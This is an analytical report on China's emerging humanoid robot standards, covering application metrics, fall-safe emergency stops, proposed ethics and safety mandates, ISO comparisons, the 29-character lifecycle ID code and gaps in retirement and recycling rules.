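These figures are uncertain because the three budgets add up to 5.8 billion yuan, not the reported 6.8 billion. If they are roughly right, State Grid is not counting on humanoids for routine substation inspection. MIIT could make the standard more useful by basing its requirements on the task. For example, requiring robots to read a pressure gauge to within 2% would let an operator compare a humanoid with a much cheaper robot dog.

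The other proposal covers home appliance factories, many of which already use humanoids, according to Tang. It would set indicators for how well the robots work and methods for measuring them, though Tang names no particular production-line job. Robot makers could use the indicators to guide development, and factories could use them to evaluate and improve their robots. The standard is also meant as a reference for other industries, but they will be able to reuse the methods more easily than any pass marks. Testers can time a robot the same way in a washing-machine plant and a warehouse, but the acceptable time will differ.

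Both documents are still proposals. At a press conference in October, Wei Wei, head of MIIT's Science and Technology Department, said the ministry's plans include faster work on application-specific standards (高, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

### A sample target for plugging in batteries

A government form shows in more detail what such indicators could look like. In June 2026 MIIT and SASAC, the regulator of China's centrally owned state companies, launched a programme to train and test robots in real workplaces. The template for the programme's work plans includes a sample entry from a battery factory. Before a battery pack leaves the line, a worker plugs in and removes test connectors that carry several hundred volts, which risks an electric arc. The factory makes many types of battery in small batches, so conventional automation is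 difficult. The sample plan would use ten robots for this job.

Its figures are a sample target for one project, not a standard. An application standard for the same job would have to define each measure more precisely.

| Measure | Sample target | What a standard would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | At least 98% correct | Which plugs, cables and sockets the test includes, and whether the robot may look twice |
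| Position | Within 0.5 mm | Where on the plug to measure, and whether every attempt must comply or only the average |
| Angle | Within 0.5° | The reference direction, such as the centre line of the socket |
| Time | At most 15 seconds per operation | When the clock starts and stops, and whether plugging in and unplugging count as one operation |
| Success | At least 99% | Whether a second try counts, and whether a working connection with a damaged plug is a success |

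Some of these measures affect each other. If a plug extends 6 cm beyond the robot's grip, a tilt of 0.5° moves its tip by about 0.5 mm. A tester who measured position at the grip could pass a robot whose plug tip was 1 mm off.

The recognition and success targets also need to be measured over the same set of attempts. If the robot misidentifies 2% of connectors and each error ruins the attempt, it can succeed in at most 98% of all attempts. It could reach 99% if it were allowed a second look, or if the tester counted only attempts in which it had identified the connector correctly. If only those attempts counted, 1,000 operations would include about 30 failures: 20 recognition errors and about 10 failures among the other 980.

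If the 99% applies to all attempts, a robot that just meets the target will fail once in every 100 operations on average. At 15 seconds per operation, it will fail about once every 25 minutes of work.

How much these failures matter depends on the recovery time, which the sample doesn't include. A robot that detects each miss and resets itself in 20 seconds could make nearly 1,900 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If a technician has to spend ten minutes restarting it each time, the number falls to about 1,370. Ten such robots would need nearly three full-time technicians, which could cancel much of the labour saving.

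Operators also need to know how many hours a robot runs between faults, because a missed plug is a different kind of failure from a broken wrist motor. If each robot broke down once in 200 working hours, a group of ten would have a breakdown about every two and a half shifts. Knowing this, the factory could decide how many spare robots to keep. The template's instructions call for measurable reliability targets from applicants, but the sample entry includes only the success rate.

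A standard would also have to set the length of the test. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. At one attempt every 15 seconds, that takes only 75 minutes, so it would reveal little about breakdowns.

### The training programme's aims and results

MIIT's Science and Technology Department, in *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), says the programme is meant to move robots from "kung fu mode" to "work mode". The joint notice from MIIT and SASAC sets three aims for the end of 2026. Humanoids and similar products should complete testing and enter regular use in a first group of representative settings. The programme should also identify more than 100 high-value uses and help create the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000, which doesn't require 10,000 robots to be at work by then.

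Ten provinces and major cities must each choose at least 20 workplaces, and each participating state company at least ten. The organisation that provides the workplace then sets detailed requirements for perception and decision-making, execution, interaction, adaptation to the environment, and reliability. The first three closely match the dimensions of TC8's grading standard, SJ/T 12355. Adaptation and reliability depend much more on the workplace, so a robot's grade can't replace an on-site test.

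According to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, users or independent bodies are to test success rates, efficiency gains, safety, reliability and economic viability. If participants report the results consistently, TC8 could use them to set realistic thresholds for application standards.

Final reports were due on 30 November, but the ministry does not appear to have published overall results by early December. The latest official figure is from 19 October, when Wei told a press conference that companies were testing and deploying robots in more than 300 priority settings. This is well above 100, but it combines trials with regular use. It may also largely reflect the quotas, since the ten provinces and cities alone had to provide at least 200 workplaces.

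Wei also expected China to make more than 100,000 humanoids this year, but production is a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do. Xiao Xiangjiang, chairman of a robot company, told China Electronics News that buyers of general-purpose humanoids were mainly universities, model factories and exhibitors.

郭 (2026), in *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地*, reports that AgiBot broadcast eight hours of live work on a tablet production line in Nanchang and planned to expand its deployment of that model to 100 robots in the third quarter. An eight-hour broadcast is better evidence than a short film, but it is still a weak test of reliability. A robot that breaks down once every 100 hours on average has about a 92% chance of finishing the broadcast without a breakdown.

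### Why homes are harder to specify

Industry experts who spoke to China Electronics News expect factories to adopt robots first, because the surroundings are fairly controlled, the tasks have clear limits, and owners can calculate costs and returns directly. They expect homes to take longer because of hardware costs, safety requirements and the difficulty of working reliably in open settings. The June notice also favours workplaces like factories, calling for sites with clear goals, known working conditions, highly standardized work and economic viability. Shanghai's application form repeats these conditions. Few homes would meet them, although Wei's October list of settings included household services.

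In the battery factory, an electrical test can show whether the robot has made the connection. Success is harder to define for a robot told to clear a kitchen table. The robot might reasonably throw away a paper napkin, but a child's drawing next to the napkin could be rubbish or a keepsake, and two people in the household might disagree about whether the robot had done the job.

Homes also vary too much for a laboratory to test every case. If the battery job involves six types of plug, four battery positions and two light levels, there are 48 combinations, and 20 attempts at each would take about four hours. A home with 100 objects, 20 surfaces and five kinds of lighting has 10,000 combinations. At 30 seconds an attempt, testing each one 20 times would take more than two months without a break, and another home would have different objects. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes training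 grounds that already record people smoothing bedsheets, but a standard still has to define a well-made bed.

A standard for household robots could test them in a model flat with objects their makers have not seen in advance. It could require a high success rate for a few common tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, and test whether the robot asks for help when unsure. It would also need stricter recovery requirements than a factory standard, because a household has no technician to restart a robot that stops in a doorway.

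## What does the sixth part, safety and ethics, require?

Safety and ethics, the sixth part of the February system, so far imposes no binding requirements. According to the official summary that 夏 and 胡 reported, its standards cover the industry's whole lifecycle and provide for safety and compliance. None of TC8's five November standards deals mainly with safety. The likely requirements must be inferred from a framework that TC8 was still researching in July and from mandatory national standards that MIIT proposed in December.

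### Why an off switch can be dangerous

An emergency stop that cuts the power can make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If a nurse pressed such a button while the robot was helping an elderly man out of a chair, it might fall on him. An ordinary factory arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor and brakes lock its joints when the power goes off.

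A robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg, with its centre of mass 85 cm above the floor, would release about 500 joules if it toppled stiffly like a pole. From a lean of 1°, it would hit the floor in under two seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). A real robot's knees would probably buckle, changing how it fell, but it would still release most of that energy. The same robot carries only 7.5 joules when walking at 0.5 metres a second, which Beijing Daily gives as the recommended top speed near people in the new national standards. The speed limit therefore does little to reduce the larger hazard, which is falling.

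A safer stop keeps the motors running until the robot has knelt or sat down, then cuts the power. This can work even if the main battery fails, because kneeling for two seconds at one kilowatt takes only about half a watt-hour, a small fraction of what a phone battery holds. But it doesn't work if the fault is in the balance software or a knee motor. It could also hurt the man in the chair if the robot is holding his arm as it kneels. A useful standard would have to define several kinds of stop and specify when the robot should use each.

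### The framework TC8 presented in July

TC8 described its progress on a safety framework during a "standards week" from 14 to 17 July. Yin Chengxin of the secretariat told 杨 that the framework's general principle is to combine active and passive safety. Yin did not define these terms, but in the car industry active safety prevents accidents, as automatic braking does, and passive safety reduces injuries when accidents happen, as airbags do.

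On a humanoid, active safety could include slowing down when someone comes near, refusing a load that is too heavy, and sitting down before the battery runs out. Passive safety could include padding, rounded edges, gaps too wide to trap a finger, and joints with mechanical dampers that slow a fall. A robot needs both because active measures depend on sensors, software and power, and a failure in one of these often makes a robot dangerous. Padding works without any of them. Padding that lets a falling robot stop over 5 cm instead of 1 cm cuts the average force to a fifth, but it also adds weight and makes the motors harder to cool.

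TC8 wants the framework to cover every technology and setting, and six stages of a robot's life: development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement. The same risk can need different protections at different stages. To reduce the danger from falls, developers can design the robot to fall away from people and have it practise this in simulation, but a technician who disconnects the battery during a repair needs another protection, such as a frame that holds the robot up.

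The framework has four aims, which are still broad:

- **Identifiable risks.** Before the robot enters the care home, its maker would have to list hazards such as a fall during a lift.
- **Constrained behaviour.** The robot would have limits it can't exceed, for example on how hard it may pull the man's arm.
- **Traceable responsibility.** After an accident, investigators could find out which robot and software version was involved, who maintained it and what commands it received. A unique identity code helps with the first step.
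- **Sustained governance.** Someone would keep monitoring accidents and revise the rules when robots or their uses change.

### Five different problems

A robot can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, so it helps to separate the subjects this part combines. The examples in the table are invented.

| Subject | What could go wrong in the care home | Published so far | Proposed or in preparation |
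|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | The robot falls on a resident | Recommended speed limit near people, in force from April 2027 | Mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker takes control of the robot | A research report on industrial embodied AI | A mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, which may apply to some robots |
| Privacy | The robot stores video of a resident washing | TC8's standard on managing training data, which covers privacy | Privacy clauses in the mandatory ethics standard |
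| Behaviour of the AI model | The robot misunderstands "stop" and keeps pulling | Test methods, but no dedicated safety standard from TC8 | A guiding document on trustworthiness |
| Ethics | The robot discourages a lonely resident from seeing friends | Guidelines for research and development | A mandatory standard on ethical design |

The secretariat of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the cybersecurity report, *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026). The report is meant as a technical reference for standards writers and covers embodied AI in industry, so it sets no rules for robots in care homes.

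The mandatory standard on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, is further along than the mandatory standards proposed for humanoids. In June, the national standardization authority ordered the drafting of basic security requirements for agent applications and allowed 18 months for the work (国家标准委, 2026). The drafters include China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre. Many robots run programs of this kind, but whether the standard applies to them will depend on how the drafters define an agent.

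For the model's behaviour, the AI subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42 is drafting *General requirements of trustworthiness for embodied intelligence* (project 20255545-Z-469), according to SESEC. In international AI standards, trustworthiness usually means the ability to meet people's expectations in a verifiable way. It can include reliability, security, transparency and privacy, so the document may overlap with most rows of the table. An obvious subject for it would be dangerous actions, such as laying a lamp cord across a candle, as one system did in November's safety test.

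The August draft guideline also includes plans for standards on ethical limits. According to 周, these would apply to both the research and development of humanoids and their use, and further standards would cover assessments of the robots' social impact. In a care home, assessors might check whether staff use the time a robot saves to be with residents, or whether the home cuts their jobs.

The Ministry of Science and Technology issued a separate set of rules on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry prominent markers showing what they are and must not imitate people in ways that could cause mistaken identification. Developers should also provide ways for a person to take over and to suspend, adjust or end an operation. Safely ending an operation takes more than cutting the power when a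 robot has to balance, so the guideline will need an accompanying technical standard.

### The mandatory standards MIIT has proposed

The most concrete plans are in the proposal for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. 周 and 张 report that it would set common minimum requirements for the whole lifecycle and divide duties among developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. MIIT says the standard is needed because humanoids are quickly coming into close contact with people in home companionship, elderly care, medical care and childcare, while the industry has no strict common rules on ethics.

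Several clauses on data would require robots to obtain informed consent, apply protections automatically in private settings, encrypt stored biometric data such as faces, and delete data after a set time. When a robot is scrapped, its data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery. While it is on, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and it would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and makers could not design it to induce emotional dependence. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

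The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026), covers this project and eight others. 周 and 张 name only two of the eight, those on electrical and mechanical safety, and the other six may not concern humanoids. At this stage people can comment on whether the projects should start, and they should be able to comment again once there are drafts.

The standards will probably not be finished for some time. In June, 国家标准委 approved 29 mandatory projects, none of them on humanoids, with deadlines of 8 to 18 months. If it approved the humanoid projects early in 2027 and allowed 12 to 18 months, the texts would be due in 2028, and manufacturers would normally get some time to adapt before the standards took effect. Robots that care homes buy next year will therefore probably not have to meet them.

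### An accident database and conditions for market entry

Yin also told 杨 that TC8 plans to build an accident database and a market-admission system based on built-in safety, along with mandatory safety guides and "red-line" standards. Yin presented these in August as next steps and gave no launch date. There is no sign that the database or the admission system is operating.

A shared database could reveal dangers that individual makers would miss. Suppose a knee fault injures someone once in every 10,000 robot-years. A maker with 500 robots would see one injury every 20 years on average, and might treat it as bad luck. A database covering 100,000 robots would record about ten a year. It would also need to record how many hours each model works, because otherwise the most widely used robot would look like the most dangerous. Near misses are useful too, because a fault that makes a robot fall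 in an empty corridor could also make it fall on someone.

Companies have a reason not to report accidents, so the least honest ones could have the best records in a voluntary database. Aviation authorities deal with this partly by requiring reports of serious accidents and protecting people who report smaller mistakes. Yin did not say whether TC8 would do either. As a standards committee, TC8 would probably need a ministry or regulator to make reporting compulsory.

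"Built-in safety" means dealing with hazards during design instead of adding warnings or guards to a finished product. For market entry, China could rely on a mandatory standard alone. Selling a robot that fails the standard would be illegal, but a regulator may discover the failure only after the sale. A stricter system would also require a certificate before sale, as China does for many electrical goods. This would catch more unsafe robots before they reached homes, but a maker that updates its walking software every few weeks would need to know which updates require a new certificate.

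### The safety initiative of February 2026

夏 and 胡 say the safety initiative that TC8 released alongside the standard system is meant to strengthen the industry's safeguards. Neither they nor SESEC list any signatories or commitments, so it is unclear what a company promises by supporting it. Such initiatives are normally public appeals that companies can ignore without breaking any rule.

TC8's initiative is easy to confuse with a later appeal from the Robot Branch of the China Machinery Industry Federation, which followed the launch of very lifelike full-size humanoids. Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* reports that the appeal asks companies to observe technology ethics strictly and strengthen the protection of personal privacy. If TC8's initiative is worded as generally, the proposed mandatory standards will matter much more.

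### How the international work compares

The closest international project is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", which is the problem with the stop button. Such robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard deals with all significant hazards in intended use and in misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a worker giving the robot a box that is too heavy.

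ISO started the project because its older standards left a gap. According to ISO's proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. In June 2026 the project was at stage 30.20, where the committee reviews a first full draft. A wider vote must still follow, so publication before late 2027 seems unlikely. A parallel project to adopt the document as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

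The ISO draft is much narrower than TC8's framework. It does not cover ethics, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It would cover a humanoid in a car factory but not the same machine in a care home. A second part will deal with integrating these robots into particular applications. ISO 13482, the service robot standard, covers robots in homes and public places. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision of that standard, completed its formal enquiry in November 2024 but does not appear to have been published.

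The scopes also differ by type of machine. A robot dog falls under the ISO draft but not under a Chinese standard for humanoids. A humanlike body on a stable four-wheeled base may fall under the Chinese standard but not the ISO draft, since it does not need to balance. Neither may cover a humanoid that a person steers throughout by remote control, even though it could do as much harm by falling on someone. ISO excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, and the August draft guideline defines humanoids as autonomous.

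ISO has a detailed draft for a narrow problem, while TC8 has a broad framework and proposals for standards. China's mechanical safety standard could use the ISO draft for factories and add rules for homes. If the Chinese and ISO standards require different kinds of emergency stop, exporters may have to design and test both.

### Which ethical rules can a laboratory test?

Many of the proposed ethics clauses describe something a tester could check, although each test would leave a question open. The example tests below do not come from the proposal.

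| Proposed rule | Possible test | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reminding people that this is a robot | Check the reminder every minute for eight hours | Whether a person with dementia understands it |
| Get confirmation before intimate contact | Give 100 commands without confirming and count how often the robot touches a dummy | Whether washing someone's back is intimate, and who can consent for a confused patient |
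| Turn off emotional mode with one control | Compare the robot's speech and gestures before and after | Whether a warm tone of voice counts as emotional |
| Destroy the data in a scrapped robot | Ask a specialist to recover files from it | Whether copies remain on a server or in a trained model |
| Carry a code that nobody can alter | Try to change or copy it with a fixed set of tools | Who is to blame for an accident |

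Fairness is also partly testable. A laboratory could measure how often the robot understands speakers of different dialects, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Testing the robot also can't show whether a care home uses it unfairly, for example by giving human carers to residents who pay more and robots to the rest. A social-impact assessment would suit that question better.

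The ban on inducing emotional dependence is harder to test. A tester could run 200 conversations in which a user says goodbye to go and meet a friend, and count how often the robot pleads or tries to make the user feel guilty. If it never did, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%. For someone who says goodbye once a day, that could still mean five incidents a year. The test would also miss robots that create dependence without manipulation, by being patient, cheerful and always available.

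Limits on "excessive" companionship have a similar problem. A standard could set a two-hour daily cap on conversation that a laboratory could easily check. But a bedridden man who talks to a robot for three hours may be better off for it, while someone who stops seeing friends to spend an hour with a robot may not be. The off control may not help much either, because the people most attached to a robot are the least likely to turn it off.

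Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports the ministry's view that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity. No laboratory can measure dignity directly, but researchers could measure some of the effects by tracking loneliness and contact with friends for a year, both in users and in similar people who have no robot. That would be much better evidence than a scripted conversation, but humanoid models go out of date so quickly that the maker might have replaced the one studied before the results arrived.

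## How does the system cover the industrial chain and a robot's whole life?

The six parts provide for nearly every business in the industrial chain and every stage of a robot's life, but most of the published standards concern design, training and components. Only one, a May 2026 group standard on managing humanoids throughout their lives, deals with maintenance, retirement and recycling. In February, 夏 and 胡 reported the official claim that the system is a top-level design for the full chain and lifecycle. That fairly describes the plan, but not yet the published standards.

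### From part makers to maintenance firms

Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat described to 杨 what four groups in the industrial chain need from standards. The official summary doesn't assign businesses to parts, so the table's second column is an inference from the summary's wording.

| Business | Main part of the system | Needs, according to Yin |
|---|---|---|
| Part makers | Limbs and components | Shared mechanical and electrical interfaces and performance tests |
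| Data and model developers | Brain-like and intelligent computing | Access to data now locked inside separate companies, faster improvement of algorithms, and lower risk through lifecycle codes and test frameworks |
| Robot makers | Complete machines and systems | Integrated hardware and software, safety certification and modular assembly |
| Operators | Applications | Robots that suit the setting, reliability and maintenance |
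| Maintenance firms | Applications | Not listed as a separate group |

The basic commonality part and the safety and ethics part apply to all five. Maintenance firms are covered least well, because Yin mentions maintenance only as something operators want. Maintenance firms also need things that operators don't, such as fault codes, spare parts and permission to open the robot.

The real chain has more links than this. In *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that one robot may combine a maker's body, another company's model, a cloud platform, and bought-in software for speech and maps. A systems integrator or distributor often installs it. Suppose the model company updates the model overnight and the robot hits a shelf the next morning. The maker tested the old model, the integrator set the speed, and the cloud platform holds the logs. To assign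 responsibility, the lawyers would ask who chose the model, who could update or stop the robot remotely, and who has the evidence.

The six parts mostly divide the field by product, so they don't show how the system covers the industrial chain or a robot's whole life. An integrator's work falls partly under complete machines and partly under applications, and a cloud platform probably belongs under computing. Distributors and recyclers have no obvious part of their own.

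### The six parts against eight stages

Official sources list different stages in a robot's life. TC8's safety framework has six, from development and training to retirement. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) leaves out training but adds manufacturing, market approval, sales and material recycling. The table below combines the two lists and shows the position in early December 2026.

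"Published" includes voluntary standards, group standards and those that take effect in 2027. "In preparation" includes proposals and early research. Most placements are inferred from the standard's subject. Tests before sale count as development.

| Stage | Basic commonality | Computing | Limbs and components | Complete machines | Applications | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Published | In preparation | Published | Published | In preparation | In preparation |
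| Training | None found | Published | None found | None found | None found | In preparation |
| Manufacture | Published | None found | Published | None found | None found | In preparation |
| Sale | Published | None found | Published | In preparation | In preparation | In preparation |
| Operation | Published | None found | None found | Published | Published | In preparation |
| Maintenance | Published | None found | None found | None found | None found | In preparation |
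| Retirement | Published | None found | None found | None found | None found | In preparation |
| Recycling | Published | None found | None found | None found | None found | In preparation |

From manufacture onwards, every entry in the basic commonality column depends on the group standard on lifecycle management, so the column is much less full than it looks. The grading standard SJ/T 12355 also supports the point-of-sale entry. No official source assigns the lifecycle standard to one of the six parts. It fits basic commonality because its codes and records apply to every humanoid, but it could equally go under safety and ethics.

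The safety and ethics column has no published standard, only TC8's unfinished framework and the proposed mandatory standards. The only published entry under applications is a group standard from Guangdong for legged robots in substations.

Some of the 22 empty cells hardly matter, because a knee joint, for example, doesn't need a training standard. The gap in computing standards for operation and maintenance is more serious. New software can change how a robot walks years after the sale, but no published standard in the table specifies which tests to repeat after an update.

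The system covers retirement and recycling the least. Training has just as many empty cells, but its one filled cell contains several detailed standards on training grounds, data management and dataset quality. SJ/T 12354 covers the destruction of training data, but it doesn't require companies to erase data stored on a robot, such as a map of a customer's factory, before scrapping it.

### A code that follows the robot

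The lifecycle standard joins the stages by giving each robot a permanent identity. TC8 began this work in February by inviting companies to cooperate on managing humanoids' identities. On 22 May, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026), TC8 launched a national lifecycle management platform. The platform is based in a Beijing development zone, and the *Specification for Full Lifecycle Management of Humanoid Robots* came out at the same time. CESI and the Chinese Institute of Electronics organised the drafting.

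The maker gives each robot a 29-character code when it leaves the factory. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), two characters identify the country, four the company, six the product model and 17 the individual robot. The code must stay the same for the robot's whole life, so an investigator could link a robot that hurt someone in 2029 to its production records from 2026.

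Xie Shaofeng, TC8's chair, gave this as a main reason for the scheme. He said that without timely and trustworthy data, it was hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect after an accident (周, 2026, *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*). A code alone can't show which one caused the accident, because it identifies the robot but doesn't record what the robot or its user did.

The specification therefore adds duties at several stages. Makers must control quality throughout production, and every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in the product information system. A service firm that replaces a key part must be authorised, link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. Before recycling, someone must erase all stored data and cancel every link to the robot's accounts and owners. Xinhua adds that makers must recall robots with a common defect, and that nobody may refurbish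 and resell scrapped robots.

The August draft guideline would extend the identity scheme with standards for defining, coding and recognising a unique identifier, as 周 reported on 24 August. Recognition could matter a lot because a printed label can peel off or end up on another robot, and a passer-by can't read a code stored in the controller unless the robot also displays it.

### What the record contains and who can see it

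Members of the public can see only basic details. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) says that anyone who sees a robot in the street can scan its code with a phone to find its manufacturer, model and production date.

The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a much larger record with hardware specifications, AI capability level, training history, repairs, work environments, joint wear and battery condition. The article's claim that the code has extra characters to cover operational data is doubtful, because joint wear changes every week and the code is fixed. Such data would have to be in a database that the code points to. The article also credits the launch to a robotics centre in Hubei province, but it may have mixed up two schemes. Three days before the Beijing launch, Ticong (2026) reported in *China Wants Humanoid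 Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* that the Hubei centre had its own numbering plan.

No published account explains who can read the fuller record. Regulators probably can, since Beijing Daily presents the platform as a tool for more precise government regulation. A repairer would need the fault history, and a second-hand buyer would want to know the battery's condition. But if the record also shows where and when a home robot has worked, sharing it could reveal when the owner is out. The scheme needs different levels of access and a rule on whether owners can see and correct their robot's record.

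Companies are also building more detailed records. In June the Shanghai humanoid centre announced a lifecycle platform that uses the same kind of 29-character code, a "black box" and an electronic fence, according to 证券时报's *“一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证* (2026). A black box normally stores what a machine did before an accident, and an electronic fence keeps it inside a permitted area. It is unclear whether the Shanghai platform feeds into the Beijing one, and if it doesn't, an investigator may have to search both.

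### Is registration compulsory?

The digital ID rules do not yet bind the whole industrial chain, although some reports suggest they do. Guangming Daily notes that only group standards existed in June, and a group standard binds only members that agree to it. Xinhua, however, describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", and Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* reports that the guidelines apply to makers, service firms, sellers, users and recyclers. 第一财经's *加强全生命周期管理，是人形机器人健康发展之基* (2026), an editorial that strongly supports the specification, argues that standards of this kind rank too low and need national regulation behind them.

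SESEC also lists a planned TC8 sector standard with almost the same title, which is still at the pre-research stage. It is probably the next version of the group standard. It would have a higher status but still be voluntary.

The platform spread quickly anyway, and by early June it covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots. Unitree had connected all its machines, and more than 30 leading makers had signed agreements to promote the scheme. Officials gave the same figure of 28,000 robots in August, so it is unclear whether registration had slowed or nobody had updated the number. MIIT expects China to make more than 100,000 humanoids this year. If the count has stayed near 28,000, most of this year's robots have no code on the platform.

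A ministry rule could make robot identification codes compulsory. On 6 November, MIIT published draft interim measures on robot product identification codes for comment until 5 December. The measures cover all types of robot, including industrial arms and service robots, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026). Makers would have to follow GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard. IT之家 explains that a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice when an administrative rule requires its use.

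That standard may not be finished. IT之家 describes it as still open for comment, although the authorities normally give a national standard its final number only on approval. Its status matters because the new code seems to differ from TC8's. Both have four segments, but the November draft lists codes for the maker, the product description, the sequence number and "other" information, with no separate country code. A different committee, the national one for robotics, manages the standard. If the two formats don't match, the makers of the 28,000 registered robots may have to issue new codes, or the platform will need a table to convert between them. A second code would weaken the scheme, whose main purpose is to give each robot a single identity.

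### The missing standards for retirement

Most humanoids last about three to five years, according to Science and Technology Daily's *“退役”潮临近，人形机器人该怎样妥善“安置”* (2026). Many of this year's robots will therefore reach the end of their lives between 2029 and 2031. Some go out of use earlier because they are outdated. Liang Dan of Ningbo University told the newspaper that universities already store old research robots or use them for demonstrations.

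The American company Figure AI disposed of its Figure 02 robots in September by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel in Finland. 黄 (2026) reports in *人形机器人退休了怎么办* that foundries in the United States and Mexico had refused the job because lithium batteries can explode in molten metal. Figure said that dismantling the robots would take too much engineering time and that selling them could leak its technology.

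Shen Kang, a technical director at the robot maker Estun, said that an experienced engineer needs one to two days to dismantle one of the company's two-legged robots, even with a full parts list and instructions. Makers glue many key parts together, and each maker uses different fasteners and wiring. At that rate, dismantling 100,000 robots would take 100,000 to 200,000 working days, or about 400 to 800 engineers for a year. A large industry could find that many engineers, but few companies would want to use theirs for this work. A standard that required removable batteries and a dismantling guide could reduce the work considerably, but it would have to apply when the robot is designed.

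He Gang, a TC8 member and professor at Xidian University, listed the standards that China still needs:

- criteria for scrapping batteries and other core parts
- methods for securely erasing data
- technical requirements for recycling batteries and rare-earth magnets
- ways to value used parts

He Gang's list highlights the weakness of the lifecycle specification, which requires people to erase data before recycling but, as far as published accounts show, doesn't explain how. A humanoid's maps and biometric data may be in its motion controllers, its sensors, a nearby computer and the cloud, so resetting the main computer would leave most copies untouched. Zhang Yan of the security company Qi An Xin said that erasure is often incomplete, that checks on it are unreliable and that nobody takes full responsibility.

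The ban on refurbishing scrapped robots also depends on the missing criteria for when to scrap a robot. Joints, sensors and controllers make up 60% to 70% of a robot's cost, according to Shen, and many still work when the robot retires. The battery typically retains about 60% of its health. Estun has written its own tests of safety, function and economic value for deciding when to scrap a robot, but Shen said that makers disagree on the criteria. One company could scrap a four-year-old robot while another sold the same model as used. The ban makes sense for a robot with a cracked frame, but if it also covered robots that are merely old, it would waste useful parts and hurt the remanufacturing businesses that robot makers have begun to build, as described in 第一财经's *机器人产业链加速搭建再制造循环利用体系* (2026). The November draft measures do at least mention using the codes for resale as well as scrapping,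 which implies a second-hand market.

A robot's life can also end because its maker goes out of business. In late 2024 the company behind Moxie, a companion robot popular with autistic children, collapsed and shut down its cloud service, and the robots could no longer hold a conversation. Similar failures are likely in China, which has more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. The lifecycle specification gives many duties to the manufacturer, but it is unclear from published accounts who takes them over after a bankruptcy. A standard could require robots to keep their basic functions without the cloud, or require makers to deposit software and repair manuals with a third party.

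### An illustration: one factory robot from joint to scrap

This example uses a hypothetical robot that plugs test connectors into battery packs, the sample job in the ministry's June template. Its makers follow every relevant Chinese standard published by early December 2026, including those that take effect in April 2027.

The story begins with a supplier of wrist joints, which fall under the system's limbs and components part. Each joint contains a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that moves by bending a flexible ring. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) reports that China has revised its two national standards for these gears for the first time in more than three decades. The supplier follows them and tests the finished joint under SJ/T 12356. It also stamps a serial number on the joint in its own format, because no published standard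 covers codes for parts. The Beijing humanoid centre's production line shows that parts can be tracked individually. Each of its robots has over 1,000 parts, all with their own "ID card", according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

Next, people steer a prototype through thousands of connections at a training ground. This step falls under computing, where SJ/T 12353 covers the site and SJ/T 12354 covers the recordings. The developer has no deployment standard to follow when installing the finished model on the robot.

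The maker assembles the robot and checks it against GB/T 48317, which falls under the "complete machines and systems" part. It then assigns the robot its 29-character code and registers it. Nothing published specifies how many robots to test in each batch, so the maker tests one in fifty and misses this robot's badly glued motor.

A battery factory buys the robot after comparing grades under SJ/T 12355, which belongs to the basic commonality part. The grade doesn't show whether the robot can handle the factory's connectors. The applications part would cover that, but it has no standard for the job, so the factory writes its own accuracy and success targets into the contract. The mandatory safety standards under the sixth part don't exist yet either, so the factory also has to decide how far workers should stand from the robot.

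After 14 months the glued motor fails. An authorised service firm replaces the whole wrist joint, links the new one to the robot's code and tests the robot again, as the lifecycle specification requires. The firm has to choose the tests, and it checks that the wrist moves accurately but doesn't repeat the connector trial. The new joint has slightly more friction, so the robot misses more sockets than before. An independent repairer might have charged less, but couldn't do the job without authorisation.

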